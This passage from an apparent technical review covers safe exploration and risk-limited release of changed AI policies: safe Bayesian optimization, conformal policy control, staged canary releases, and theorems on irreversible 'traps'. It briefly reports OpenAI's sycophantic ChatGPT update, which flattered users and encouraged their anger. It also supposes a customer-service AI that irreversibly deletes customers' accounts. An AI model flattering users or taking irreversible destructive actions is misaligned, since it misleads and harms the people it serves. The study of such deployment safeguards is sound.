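The true average at the tested setting is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L × d between that setting and the other one. If the limits E and L are both right, every trial is certain to be safe. The Gaussian process still helps to choose among safe settings, but a bad model can now waste trials without making them unsafe. In the same tests, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a final result of 90.9%, better than any version of SafeOpt.

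In these tests, Fiedler and colleagues calculated LoSBO's slope limit from the true curve and added 10%, an advantage a company would not have. In a later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest taking the limit from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. This is reasonable when engineers understand the physics of the machine. It is less clear how anyone would know the most a customer's satisfaction could change when the required confidence changes by one percentage point.

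The method also needs a limit on noise, but customers' scores have a standard deviation of 8 and no firm limit. Even if the company assumed that scores stay within 16 points of the average, a customer's score would have to exceed 25.5 to show that any new setting was safe. The company could treat the average of 1,000 customers as one result with an E of 0.5, but that limit holds only with some probability, so the guarantee would no longer be certain.

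LoSBO is also not guaranteed to find a good setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual situations, although they did not come across one. Like SafeOpt, it checks a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters to adjust at once. Fiedler and colleagues offer a variant that avoids the grid and keeps the safety guarantee.

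### Estimating smoothness from the data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that slope and noise limits are usually unknown too, and that a slope limit is about as hard to estimate as a norm. They keep the norm and estimate it as results come in. Their system generates 1,000 random curves that fit the results so far and uses a norm near the largest among them as its bound. As data accumulate, the curves become more alike and the bound gets tighter.

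The system also estimates the norm separately for small regions around the settings it has tried. A curve is often roughest at unsafe settings, such as those where a robot loses its balance, which the system does not need to try. Local bounds let it explore faster where the curve is smooth.

In a test on 200 artificial curves, the bound was too low for two. With the chosen parameters, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that the bound is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. Allowing another 1% for noise leaves a guaranteed probability of about 89% that every trial is safe. The bound did much better than that in the test, but many companies would want a stronger guarantee.

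The promise also depends on the true curve's norm behaving like one more draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random curves. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on the unknown curve. Their 200 test curves came from a similar random construction, so the test provides little evidence about curves of a different kind. Their method also stayed safe when they used it to tune policies for six simulated control tasks, with up to eight settings each. SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm often broke the limit, for instance by crashing a simulated lunar lander. On a real pendulum, their method improved the controller over 30 trials, all of them safe.

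### Accepting a known rate of violations

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that correct a model's uncertainty estimates by checking how often the model has been wrong. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) apply it to this problem in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*. They assume nothing about the curve's smoothness, but accept that a chosen share of trials will be unsafe.

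Their method keeps a running score that rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one. A higher score widens the intervals and shrinks the safe set. With a target of 5%, an unsafe trial raises the score roughly 19 times as much as a safe one lowers it. If the score reaches 1, the intervals become infinitely wide, and the system may use only the settings known to be safe at the start. This lowers the score and keeps the share of unsafe trials over the whole run within the target, whatever the shape of the curve.

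This guarantee is useful for someone who can tolerate some failures, but it gives up the per-trial cap. In a run of 1,000 trials, 50 customers may get an unsafe setting, and the method does not limit how much each of them loses. Safe trials offset unsafe ones, as they do under a cumulative cap.

The basic version also works only if the operator can observe without error whether each trial was safe. A second version allows for noisy observations if the operator knows a limit on how likely large errors are, and it then meets the target with a chosen probability. The customer-service company would struggle to use either version, because one customer's score is very weak evidence of whether a setting's average is below 9.5.

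### Limits on the cost that actually occurs

All these methods limit the average result of a setting, so a customer can still do very badly on a setting that counts as safe. The algorithm that Dragazis and Pacchiano published in August 2026 limits the actual loss on each trial. It doesn't need a known safe dose to start from, because in their model the expected loss and its random variation both fall to zero as the dose does.

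Suppose a drug's side effects must stay below 2 on some scale, with at most a 2.5% chance of exceeding that on any one trial. At full dose, the expected side effects are at most 3, and the random variation has a standard deviation of 1. The safety margin for random variation is √(2 ln 40), or about 2.72. The first patient can receive a dose with at most 2 / (3 + 2.72), or about 35%, of the full effect. If later data show that the expected side effects at full dose are at most 1, the limit rises to 54%. If they were zero, the limit would still be 74%, because random variation alone could push the side effects of a full dose above 2.

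After each trial, the algorithm divides the observed benefit and harm by the effect of the dose to estimate what a full dose might have done. The highest plausible harm determines the largest permitted dose. The patient gets that dose if the highest plausible benefit is positive, and no dose otherwise. In this model, a small dose is as informative as a large one because the random variation shrinks along with the effect. The customer-service company's blended test needed a hundred times as many customers because customers' scores vary just as much at 79% as at 70%.

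Dragazis and Pacchiano prove that their algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials. The proof assumes that the operator knows how the effect depends on the dose and has valid limits on the noise and on the size of the unknown weights. The algorithm's advantage over one that limits only the expected cost was largest under the strictest of the ten caps they tried. Their algorithm exceeded that cap on 0.02% of trials, compared with 23.9% for the other.

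They also tested the algorithm on NASA's records of ageing batteries, with the electric current as the dose, the change in voltage as the benefit and the temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and used the fitted weights as the truth to compare against, so the experiment could not show what happens when the linear assumption is wrong. They leave a thorough clinical test to future work because they had no large set of medical records with enough detail about each patient.

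### Handing over to a safe policy partway through

If a trial consists of many steps, the system can start with an exploring policy and switch to a safe one before the trial goes wrong. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, develop an algorithm called SOOPER that works this way. Its safe policy, or *policy prior*, comes from a simulator or from old data, and is cautious but not especially good at the task. Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

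cost so far + highest plausible cost of taking this action and then following the safe policy < limit

Suppose the limit on harm for an episode is 10 and the harm so far is 4. The system goes ahead with a proposed action if that action and the safe policy after it could cause another 5, but the safe policy takes over if they could cause another 7. The full formula gives later harm less weight. A customer-service AI could do something similar within a conversation by trying a new approach and returning to the baseline procedure while there was still time to fix any problems.

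SOOPER trains its exploring policy in a simulation learned from real data. A simulated episode ends when the safe policy would take over, and the exploring policy then receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the safe policy would earn. The exploring policy therefore learns to avoid the handover if a better safe route exists. It also earns a bonus for visiting situations that the system is uncertain about, which encourages it to explore near the limit of what is safe. Wendl and colleagues illustrate how a search that stays within the current set of safe policies can miss the best one. A knowledge gradient restricted to the current safe settings has the same problem.

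Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost of every episode stays within the limit and the total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof requires a safe policy that meets the limit under every model of the world that is plausible at the start. From any situation, this policy's expected cost must also be no higher than that of the best policy that respects the limit. The proof also needs known slope limits and a known bound on a norm, so it has the same difficulty that Fiedler and colleagues found in SafeOpt. In the practical version, several neural networks predict what will happen next, and the disagreement between their predictions is the measure of uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues found this measure reliable in their experiments, but it is a heuristic, like SafeOpt's fixed β.

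SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the safe policy had trained on. It also did at least as well as any other method that respected the limit. In another simulated task, it improved on a safe policy learned from 2 million recorded steps. Wendl and colleagues then used it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. In five repetitions, the car eventually earned about twice the reward of the original safe policy, and its measured costs stayed within the limit during training.

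Unless stated otherwise, the measured costs are averages over 128 runs, so single runs may have exceeded the limit even where the average did not. The guarantee also covers only the expected cost of an episode, so the actual cost can exceed the limit. Wendl and colleagues leave two harder problems open: guaranteeing with high probability that the system avoids particular dangerous states, and learning from a single continuous run in which the system never gets to start again.

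## Releasing a changed policy in steps

The methods described so far choose among options that someone listed in advance, such as two procedures or a range of confidence settings. An updated language model is a new *policy*, a complete rule for choosing actions. It is harder to test because it can change every reply the system gives. Most replies may get slightly better while a few get much worse. The company cannot test them one by one, since most exact replies never occur twice.

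Companies usually release a changed policy to a few users first, watch what happens, and then widen the release or withdraw it. Engineers call this a *canary release*. All the teams interviewed for *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), a study of products with built-in language models, work this way. At Microsoft, a new version passes through several groups of users, called rings, before it reaches the public.

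A release in steps can still go wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage their anger. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI started the full release on a Thursday and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not describe tying the speed of the release to a limit on harm.

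Researchers have proposed making that connection either by limiting how far the new policy may depart from the old one or by limiting how many users get the new version.

### Judging a new policy from old records

Suppose the customer-service AI can respond to a disputed bill in three ways. The company knows how often the old policy chooses each one and how often the new policy would. In some cases, a mistake leaves the customer with a wrong bill.

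| Action | Old policy | New policy | New ÷ old | Cases ending in a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the charge | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 2% |
| Offer a credit | 15% | 30% | 2 | 6% |
| Cancel the charge | 5% | 20% | 4 | 20% |

The old policy makes a mistake in 3.5% of cases. The company can work out the new policy's rate without trying it on anyone, by reweighting its old records. The new policy would cancel charges four times as often, so each old record of a cancelled charge counts four times. Each record of an explained charge counts 0.625 times. In general:

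expected loss under the new policy = average over old records of (new probability / old probability) × loss

The result here is 6.8%. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) build on this calculation. They point out that a system can calculate exactly how likely each policy is to choose an action, even though the response to that action is unknown. If customers respond to each action as they did before, any change in risk comes entirely from the change in these probabilities.

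In this method, "loss" is the harm itself, such as a mistake, not the difference from the baseline. A company whose cap allows 1.5 percentage points more mistakes than the baseline's 3.5% would therefore set its tolerance at 5%, which the new policy would exceed.

### Letting the new policy go only so far

The company does not have to reject the new policy outright. It can put a limit, β, on how much likelier than before any action may become:

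clipped probability = min(new probability, β × old probability) / total

The total is the sum of the numerators over all actions, so the probabilities add up to one. Customers get the new policy unchanged when β is 4 or more, and the old policy when β is 0.625, the smallest ratio in the table. When β is about 1.67, the system explains the charge in 60% of cases, offers a credit in 30% and cancels the charge in 10%, which makes its expected rate of mistakes exactly 5%.

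With three actions, the company can calculate these probabilities directly. A language model has too many possible replies for that, so the system accepts or rejects drafts instead:

1. The new policy drafts an action.
2. The system divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one.
3. If the ratio is at most β, the system uses the draft. If the ratio is higher, it uses the draft with probability β / ratio.
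4. If it rejects the draft, it starts again.

With β at 1.67, the system accepts every explanation, five of every six credits, and five of every twelve cancellations. It rejects about one draft in six overall, and customers see only the accepted action. If β is close to its minimum, drafting with the old policy wastes less computation. The system accepts a draft from the old policy with probability ratio / β, or always if that value exceeds one. The company can change its tolerance later without retraining either model.

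### Choosing the limit without fooling oneself

The company does not know the true rates of mistakes and can only estimate them from its records, so some of its risk estimates will be too low by chance. If it estimates the risk for many values of β and picks the highest one that looks safe, it is more likely to pick a value whose risk it has underestimated.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a remedy for a simpler problem. It extends conformal prediction, the approach behind the method that kept a running score of unsafe trials, to losses of many kinds. Suppose a company has to choose a setting using n past cases. It imagines one more case with the worst possible loss, B, and requires

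(sum of past losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ tolerance

With 99 past cases and a tolerance of 5%, a setting passes if it makes at most four mistakes. If the next case is like the past ones, its expected loss is then within the tolerance. This guarantee holds only if a more cautious setting never increases the loss in any case. *Conformal Risk Control* gives a counterexample in which, without that condition, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum.

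Clipping does not meet the condition. Raising β may first make a risky action more common and then a safe one, so the risk can go up and come down again. Prinster and colleagues therefore start at the old policy and raise β step by step. At each step they do the following:

1. They give each old record a weight, its action's clipped probability divided by its probability under the policies that produced the records.
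2. They add an imaginary record with the largest weight any action could have and the worst possible loss.
3. They calculate the weighted average loss and compare it with the tolerance.
4. If the average is within the tolerance, they go on to the next value of β. At the first failure they stop and use the last value that passed.

Suppose the company has 1,000 records that match the table exactly. The imaginary mistake lowers the permitted β from 1.67 to about 1.51, and the clipped policy then makes mistakes in about 4.8% of cases. With 10,000 records, the imaginary mistake lowers the permitted β only to about 1.65.

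*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) also removes the condition, but for settings that directly affect the loss. Prinster and colleagues adjust the policy instead, because a company can make its AI cancel fewer charges but can't reduce the loss from each wrong cancellation.

### What the guarantee covers

Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

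where α is the tolerance and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in proportion, if one record were swapped for another. The second term means that the expected loss may slightly exceed the tolerance. With α at 5%, B at 1 and ε at 1%, the bound is about 5.95%.

A single record can change the permitted β considerably. If one more of the company's 50 cancelled charges had been a mistake, β would fall from 1.51 to 1.37. Most swaps change it much less, and ε is an average over all swaps. A company with few records of the actions the new policy favours should still set its tolerance below what it can accept.

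The method requires only that the policy change smoothly, whereas SafeOpt needs a limit on how sharply results can change from one setting to the next. Clipping ensures this smoothness, because raising β by 10% cannot raise any action's probability by more than 10%.

The theorem does need several other things to be true:

- The old policy's expected loss must be within the tolerance.
- The loss must have a known maximum. A yes-or-no mistake does, but the running example's outcome scale has no fixed ends.
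- The system must know both policies' probabilities for every action, and any action that the new policy might take must have had some chance under the old one. Mixing a little of the old policy into the new one takes care of part of this, but an action that the old policy never took has left no records.
- Customers must bring the same mix of problems as before and respond to each action in the same way. If a price rise brings in a wave of angry complaints, the company has to choose β again.

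The theorem also assumes exact weights. Once several policies have contributed records, computing exact weights takes far too long, because the formula involves every order in which the records could have arrived. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all the records as coming from one mixture of the past policies and estimate the largest weight from samples, an approximation that the guarantee does not strictly cover.

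Even with exact weights, the guarantee is an average over customers and over chance variation in the records, much like the cap that a company applies before tossing a coin. A customer whose charge the system cancels still has a 20% chance of a wrong bill, and the mistakes may fall mostly on one group. Prinster and colleagues say that this kind of guarantee is more informative about whether a policy is safe for a population than about a particular action for a particular person.

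### Tests on medical answers, data selection and molecules

The medical test used the step-by-step search without the policy controller. GPT-3.5 had answered about 4,850 medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into single claims. The system deleted claims whose confidence was below a threshold. This threshold was the setting, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. A stricter threshold can increase this share. For example, if one of an answer's ten claims is false, deleting two true ones raises the false share from 10% to 12.5%.

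For tolerances from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the tolerance. The method also kept at least as many true claims as either of two alternative methods, and often many more. A claim counted as false if GPT-3.5 classified it as unsupported by a reference answer, so the test measured medical accuracy only indirectly, through agreement with the reference answers.

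The test of *active learning*, in which a system chooses the data it will learn from, did use the policy controller. Its three datasets covered a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The system started with 48 records and picked ten more, favouring those it was uncertain about. Prinster and colleagues had made unusual records likely to be labelled forbidden, so this selection rule led the system towards forbidden choices. With a tolerance of 20%, the controller kept the rate of forbidden choices at the target while predictions improved, in some cases more than they did without it. Forbidden records also had noisier labels in this test, which gave the controlled system an advantage.

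In the third test, a language model with only 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, standing in for molecules, and an artificial function scored them. Some sequences were infeasible, like a protein that no cell can make. The share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80% without the controller, but followed the chosen tolerance with it. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts. An infeasible sequence harms nobody, so a tolerance of 60% is reasonable in this test. The experiments do not show how the controller performs with a large language model, real users and a tolerance of a few per cent.

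### Long answers break the calculation

Reweighting becomes much harder when an action is a long piece of text. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If the new model multiplies the probability of each token by 1.01, a 1,000-token answer becomes about 21,000 times more likely. According to *VESPO* (2026), the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

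Real models can differ by far more. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares a model's first-turn and second-turn policies on competition maths problems. The average logarithm of the ratio for a whole answer was about 142, which corresponds to a ratio with 62 digits. Clipping prevents such a ratio from dominating the estimate, but with β at 1.5, the system would reject practically every draft with a ratio that high, and the company would gain nothing from its new model.

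Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting with five policies on almost 5,000 prompts that people had put to chatbots. The method correctly identified the better of two policies 47% of the time, about as good as guessing, even after they kept a few records from dominating the average. It failed mainly because the old model had rarely written the kinds of answers that the new ones would write. The calculated probabilities were also unreliable. For a near-copy of the old model, the weights should have left all the data usable, but the effective amount was only 26%.

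Landesberg and Narayan think that reweighting may still work for short outputs, nearly identical models and choices among tools. The customer-service company could therefore apply the ratio limit to the choice among explaining, crediting and cancelling, and keep using the old model to write the text. The wording would not improve, but the company could control the decisions with the largest consequences.

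For long answers, one recommended method is to have the new model answer old prompts and another model score the answers, then correct those scores using a small number of trusted ratings. In a test, this identified the better policy in 94% of pairs, and no user had to receive a bad answer. However, the trusted ratings came from GPT-5, so the test does not show how well such scores predict effects on users.

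### Setting the number of users from a loss budget

If the company cannot calculate these probabilities or does not trust them, it can treat the new version as a black box and limit how many people get it. Many release schedules ignore results. Apple's App Store, for instance, lets developers release an update on a fixed seven-day schedule. *Balance Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) instead calculates the size of each stage from a loss budget and a permitted chance of exceeding it, both of which the company picks in advance.

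At each stage, the company randomly assigns up to half of arriving users to the new version. An even split gives the most precise comparison, so the company aims to reach it as soon as the budget allows. The loss is the total amount by which users on the new version fare worse than they would have on the old one. The company estimates it by comparing the two groups.

The theorem behind the method divides the permitted chance among the stages. Let δ be the permitted chance for the whole release and Δₜ the chance allowed at stage t. The company chooses these so that

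(1 − Δ₁) × (1 − Δ₂) × … × (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ

Before each stage, the method picks a number of users small enough that, given the results so far and assuming the budget has not yet run out, the chance of exceeding the budget at this stage is at most Δₜ. The budget therefore lasts through the first stage with probability at least 1 − Δ₁, through the first two with probability at least (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂), and so on. The product over all stages is at least 1 − δ, so the budget lasts through the whole release with at least that probability. If the estimates show that the budget has certainly run out, nobody else gets the new version.

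With ten equal stages and an overall δ of 5%, each stage gets about 0.51%. The company does not have to fix the number of stages in advance. It can also hold back part of the 5% for later, which helps if engineers expect to improve the new version along the way.

### Thirteen users out of 500

In the simulations, 500 users arrive at each of ten stages, the loss budget is 500 points and δ is 5%. Before the release, the company knows almost nothing about how the versions perform, so its prior for each version's average outcome has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Individual outcomes have a variance of 10.

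Suppose m users get the new version at the first stage. The expected total difference is zero because both priors have the same mean. Its variance is

m² × (100 + 100) + m × (10 + 10)

The first part comes from uncertainty about the averages. It grows with m² because everyone on the new version shares the same unknown average, so if that average is bad, doubling the number of users doubles the total loss. The second part comes from individual luck, which partly cancels out across users.

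A normally distributed quantity has a 0.51% chance of falling more than 2.568 standard deviations below its mean. The company therefore needs

2.568 × √(200m² + 20m) ≤ 500

The left side is about 474 with 13 users and about 510 with 14, so 13 of the first 500 users get the new version. The number is this small almost entirely because the averages are uncertain. If luck were the only source of variation, the budget would allow the full 250.

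The company learns enough from the first stage to make the second much larger. If the 13 users averaged one point more than the others, 250 users get the new version next. If they averaged one point less, the number still rises to 139, because the company now knows that the new version is not a disaster and can tolerate 139 people losing about a point each.

The method expands the release as fast as the budget allows, even if the new version is probably worse. By the end of the second stage, 152 people would have used the new version, and the standard error of the estimated difference would be about 0.28 points. A company that sees a loss of one point at that precision should withdraw the new version. It needs a separate rule for withdrawal, since Li, Mao and Bojinov's method only limits the harm a bad version can do.

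The customer-service company knows the baseline's average and has a much narrower prior for the new procedure. Suppose it divides its 100,000 customers into ten stages of 10,000 and keeps the budget of 500 points and the δ of 5%. By the same calculation, 69 customers get the new procedure at the first stage. If those 69 customers average 9 points, 77 customers get it at the second stage. If they average 12, about 570 do.

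The budget determines how gradual the release is. A cap of 0.5 points per customer allows a total of 50,000 points by the end. With that budget, the method would immediately give the new procedure to 5,000 of the first 10,000 customers.

### How often the budget ran out

Li, Mao and Bojinov ran each of five simulated releases 5,000 times, with a budget of 500 points and a δ of 5%:

| Simulated outcomes | Runs that exceeded the budget |
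|---|---|
| Normally distributed | 1.22% |
| Each user's outcomes on the two versions correlated | 1.52% |
| Yes-or-no | 1.30% |
| More extreme values than a normal distribution | 1.24% |
| New version getting steadily worse | 18.28% |

In the first four cases, the two versions' averages differed by a constant one point. The paper is inconsistent about which version was better, but the new version is worse in its figures for the yes-or-no case and the case with extreme values. The method assumes normally distributed outcomes, but departing from that assumption made little difference because totals over many users are close to normal.

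The budget ran out much less often than the permitted 5%, partly because the prior included far worse versions than those in the simulations. The guarantee is an average over the prior, so the risk for a particular version can be higher than 5%. If the new version were 40 points worse, the first 13 users would lose about 520 points in total, and the budget would probably run out after one stage. Such a version is very unlikely under the prior, so it barely affects the average.

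In the last simulation, the new version started equal to the old one and got a point worse at every stage. The method predicts the next stage from the average of all earlier ones, so its predictions were always too optimistic. A company that releases new versions as quickly as Composer's developer would have the same problem if it pooled results from successively worse versions.

Releasing a model in steps is also harder when users' behaviour is changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary releases come from ordinary software, and that researchers have done little formal work on using them for models in these conditions. The old and new versions are compared while behaviour is shifting, and the shift may have corrupted the data that the new model learned from. The paper's framework therefore tests different lengths for the comparison period and different thresholds for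 returning to the old version, which engineers often set by custom.

The calculation also assumes that one user's treatment does not affect another's outcome and that a stage stops when the company wants it to. OpenAI's return to the old model took about a day. Intercom's Fin handles about 280,000 conversations in that time, so a company should set aside part of the budget for the time it takes to withdraw a bad version.

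### Thompson sampling and the LinkedIn schedule

Li, Mao and Bojinov compared their method with a form of Thompson sampling developed for clinical trials. If p is the current probability that the new version is better, each user gets it with probability

pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)

where c is a number that the operator chooses. With c at 1, this is ordinary Thompson sampling. The customer-service company starts with p at 31%, so 31% of its first customers would get the new procedure. With c at 5, under 2% would.

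The simulated version was worse than the old one at first but improved at every stage until it was better. With a low c, Thompson sampling gave the new version to too many users too early. With a high c, it expanded the release too slowly, even after the version had improved. Thompson sampling also exceeded the budget, because its formula does not include one. The comparison mainly shows that adjusting c is a poor substitute for stating a limit. For the same kind of version, holding back some of the budget in the early stages led to a faster release later, because more of the budget was left once the version had become good.

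They also reconstructed a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. Individual records were private, so they simulated users from each stage's averages and variances. LinkedIn's staff had chosen their schedule without a budget, but it roughly matched what the method would have produced with a budget of 1,500 points, a δ of 1% and most of the budget held back at first. Li, Mao and Bojinov suggest that this kind of comparison could be used to work out how much risk a past release implicitly accepted. But other combinations of budget and tolerance might fit just as well. The new version was also at least as good as the old one at every stage, so the example cannot show how well the method protects users from a bad release.

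### Choosing a procedure, or using both

Conformal policy control is the better choice when actions are short, the company knows their probabilities, and it has many records from the old policy. It limits the expected harm from the first customer onwards, without a trial period in which some people get the untested policy in full. It suits decisions about refunds or which tool to call, and the harm it measures can be unrelated to the outcome the company wants to improve.

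Phased release is more practical for a new language model that writes long answers, because it needs only measured outcomes from both versions. It limits the total loss, like the budgets in conservative bandits, and leaves the first 13 users exposed to whatever the new version does. Li, Mao and Bojinov also describe an extension that can count the worst effect among several measures, but it needs more computation and generally allows fewer users per stage. With either procedure, the limit applies only to harm the company measures. In OpenAI's A/B test, the measured results were good, so a loss budget based on them would have allowed a fast release.

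A company could clip the new policy and then release the clipped version in stages. Clipping keeps the new version close to the old one, and the stages let the company check whether customers respond as it expects from its records. If clipping reduced both the expected difference and the uncertainty about it to a tenth of their original size, the first stage in the running example could include 248 customers instead of 69.

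Neither paper tests this combination. Raising β after every successful stage would be dangerous, because each increase makes the policy more like the untested one. Results may then get worse from stage to stage, as they did in the simulation where the budget ran out in 18% of runs. It would be safer to treat each new value of β as a separate release, with its own share of the budget and of the permitted chance of exceeding it.

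The stages also produce randomised data, which can help the company decide who should get the new version next. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) uses such data to limit the probability that a person gets a new treatment and fares worse than they would have without it. For each new person, the method tests the hypothesis that the treatment would do harm and gives the treatment only if the evidence against harm is strong enough.

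The data can rule out harm in some cases. If outcomes are yes or no, a customer whose problem the new version solved could not have done better with the old one. Jin and Egami's test uses this kind of partial evidence. Its guarantee holds for any number of records and does not depend on a correct model of how people respond, as long as new users resemble those in the trial.

But the limit applies to the whole population. With a limit of 5%, a company that gives the new version to 10% of its customers could harm half of them and still comply. If it gave the new version to a random 5% of customers, it would comply no matter how bad that version was.

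## Harm that cannot be undone

The limits described so far are designed for losses the company can make up for. Good service refills the loss budget, and the company can return to the baseline after a bad trial. But returning to the baseline does not help a customer who has lost the only copy of her family photos.

Suppose the new procedure lets the AI close accounts and delete their contents. For 9,999 customers in 10,000, it works exactly as well as the baseline. The remaining customer loses something that nobody can restore, which the company counts as a loss of 5,000 points. The expected loss is 5,000 / 10,000, or 0.5 points per customer, so the procedure meets the cap. If all 100,000 customers get it, about ten will suffer that loss.

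### Testing for a rare harm

An ordinary trial on 1,000 customers would probably miss the problem, because it has about a 90% chance of including no such loss, and its results would then look just like the baseline's. The usual confidence bounds don't help, because they assume that single outcomes have a standard deviation of 8 points, while the true figure is about 51 once the rare loss is included.

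The company could count harmful events instead. If each trial causes one with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that p is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 trials without a single event. If p is exactly 1 in 10,000, that many trials would harm three people on average, with only a 5% chance of harming no one. A procedure ten times safer would pass the test about 74% of the time.

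A busy system such as Intercom's Fin would get through 30,000 trials in less than three hours. A clean record at that point would be very weak evidence that the trials did no harm, because harm can appear after the test ends. A customer who has lost her photos may not look for them until the following year.

### Why most guarantees assume recoverable errors

Liaw and Plaut (2026) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all the theory of learning by trial and error assumes that a system can recover from any mistake. In bandit problems, this assumption is usually a limit on losses. With an α of 10%, for example, Conservative UCB needs only nine baseline customers to cover one trial of an unknown option, because it assumes that no option averages below zero. If that option might average −4,990, covering one trial would take 4,999 baseline customers, and the company could fit only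 20 trials into 100,000 customers. If the option's average had no lower limit, no number of baseline customers would be enough.

When actions have lasting effects, theorists usually assume either that the system can get from any state to any other, as Garcelon and colleagues did, or that it starts afresh with each episode. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious approach, which is to compare the system with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, a system that has made an irreparable mistake can still get a perfect score, because all its remaining options may be equally bad.

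Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a *trap* as a state that, once entered, rules out good long-run results. She notes that sufficiently general learning algorithms with guarantees for repeated episodes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they never entirely stop exploring. That is acceptable for a simulated robot that is reset after each episode. A customer-service AI also starts afresh with every conversation, but the harm it does to a customer, such as emptying their account, can remain after the conversation ends.

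### Heaven or hell

Without such an assumption, no system can learn safely by trial and error alone. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the system has no way to tell in advance which is which. Kosoy describes two possible worlds that differ only in which of two actions leads into the trap. Whatever rule a system follows, in at least one of these worlds it has at least an even chance of picking the wrong action first. If each of 100,000 trials is worth a point, its expected regret in that world is about 50,000. The system cannot collect more data before deciding, because trying an action is the only way to learn about it.

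Liaw and Plaut prove two related results about a system that can choose to do nothing. On each trial, it sees a case and either *abstains*, which always scores 0, or *commits* to a policy it learned earlier. Committing never scores more than 1 but can score arbitrarily far below zero. It works well on familiar cases, and its score can change by at most L per unit of distance from them.

In the first theorem, a system that always commits on its first trial can have infinite expected regret. Suppose committing scores 1 − L × distance. The expected regret on the first trial is then at least

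L × average distance − 1

which is infinite if the average distance is. An average can be infinite even though every single distance is finite. Say that L is 1, and that half of all cases lie beyond distance 2, a tenth beyond 10, a hundredth beyond 100, and so on. Cases between 1 and 10 add about 2.3 points to the average loss, cases between 10 and 100 add another 2.3, and the total never stops growing. The same problem affects any system that explores without considering how unfamiliar a case is. Standard bandit algorithms do this when they begin by trying every option once.

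The second theorem describes a situation in which caution does not help either. There are T trials, and every case lies at distance T. Two worlds are equally likely. Committing always scores 1 in the good world and 1 − L × T in the bad one. Abstaining reveals nothing, so whether the system ever commits cannot depend on which world it is in. If it does commit at some point, there is an even chance that this is the bad world, so its regret averages at least (L × T − 1) / 2. If it never commits, there is an even chance that it has missed a point on every trial, so its regret averages at least T / 2. Its overall expected regret is therefore at least

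min((L × T − 1) / 2, T / 2)

With L at 1 and 100,000 trials, that is about 50,000 points, whatever the system does.

Both situations are extreme, because no company can lose an infinite amount and the second theorem relies on cases that become stranger as the number of trials grows. The model is also lenient in that, as Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, any single loss becomes tolerable if the system runs for long enough, which is not true of a death.

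### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that no system can be guaranteed, in every *computable* environment, to explore enough to become optimal eventually while staying out of serious trouble. A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The paper uses "optimal" in a lenient sense, since the agent only has to approach the best result available from its current position.

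Their theorem shows that, for any event the agent might cause, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent eventually loses any real opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, "incapacitated".

To see why, suppose the agent has pressed a red button several times with no good result. In some computable world that matches the real one so far, the next press brings maximum reward forever. The guarantee has to hold in that world too, so the agent must press the button again at some point. The same reasoning applies after every press, so the agent keeps pressing for as long as it can. If each press has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 presses is about 0.005%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

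The proof assumes that the agent's prospects in the real world never approach permanent maximum reward, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. An agent that already had perfect prospects would have no reason to press the button.

The theorem gives no estimate of how long any of this takes, so a system might serve 100,000 customers without disaster. It also does not cover agents with weaker aims, such as doing at least as well as a trusted policy. Losing an opportunity can also be good. If the company withdraws the AI's permission to delete accounts, the AI becomes "incapacitated" with respect to deletion, and its customers' photos are safer.

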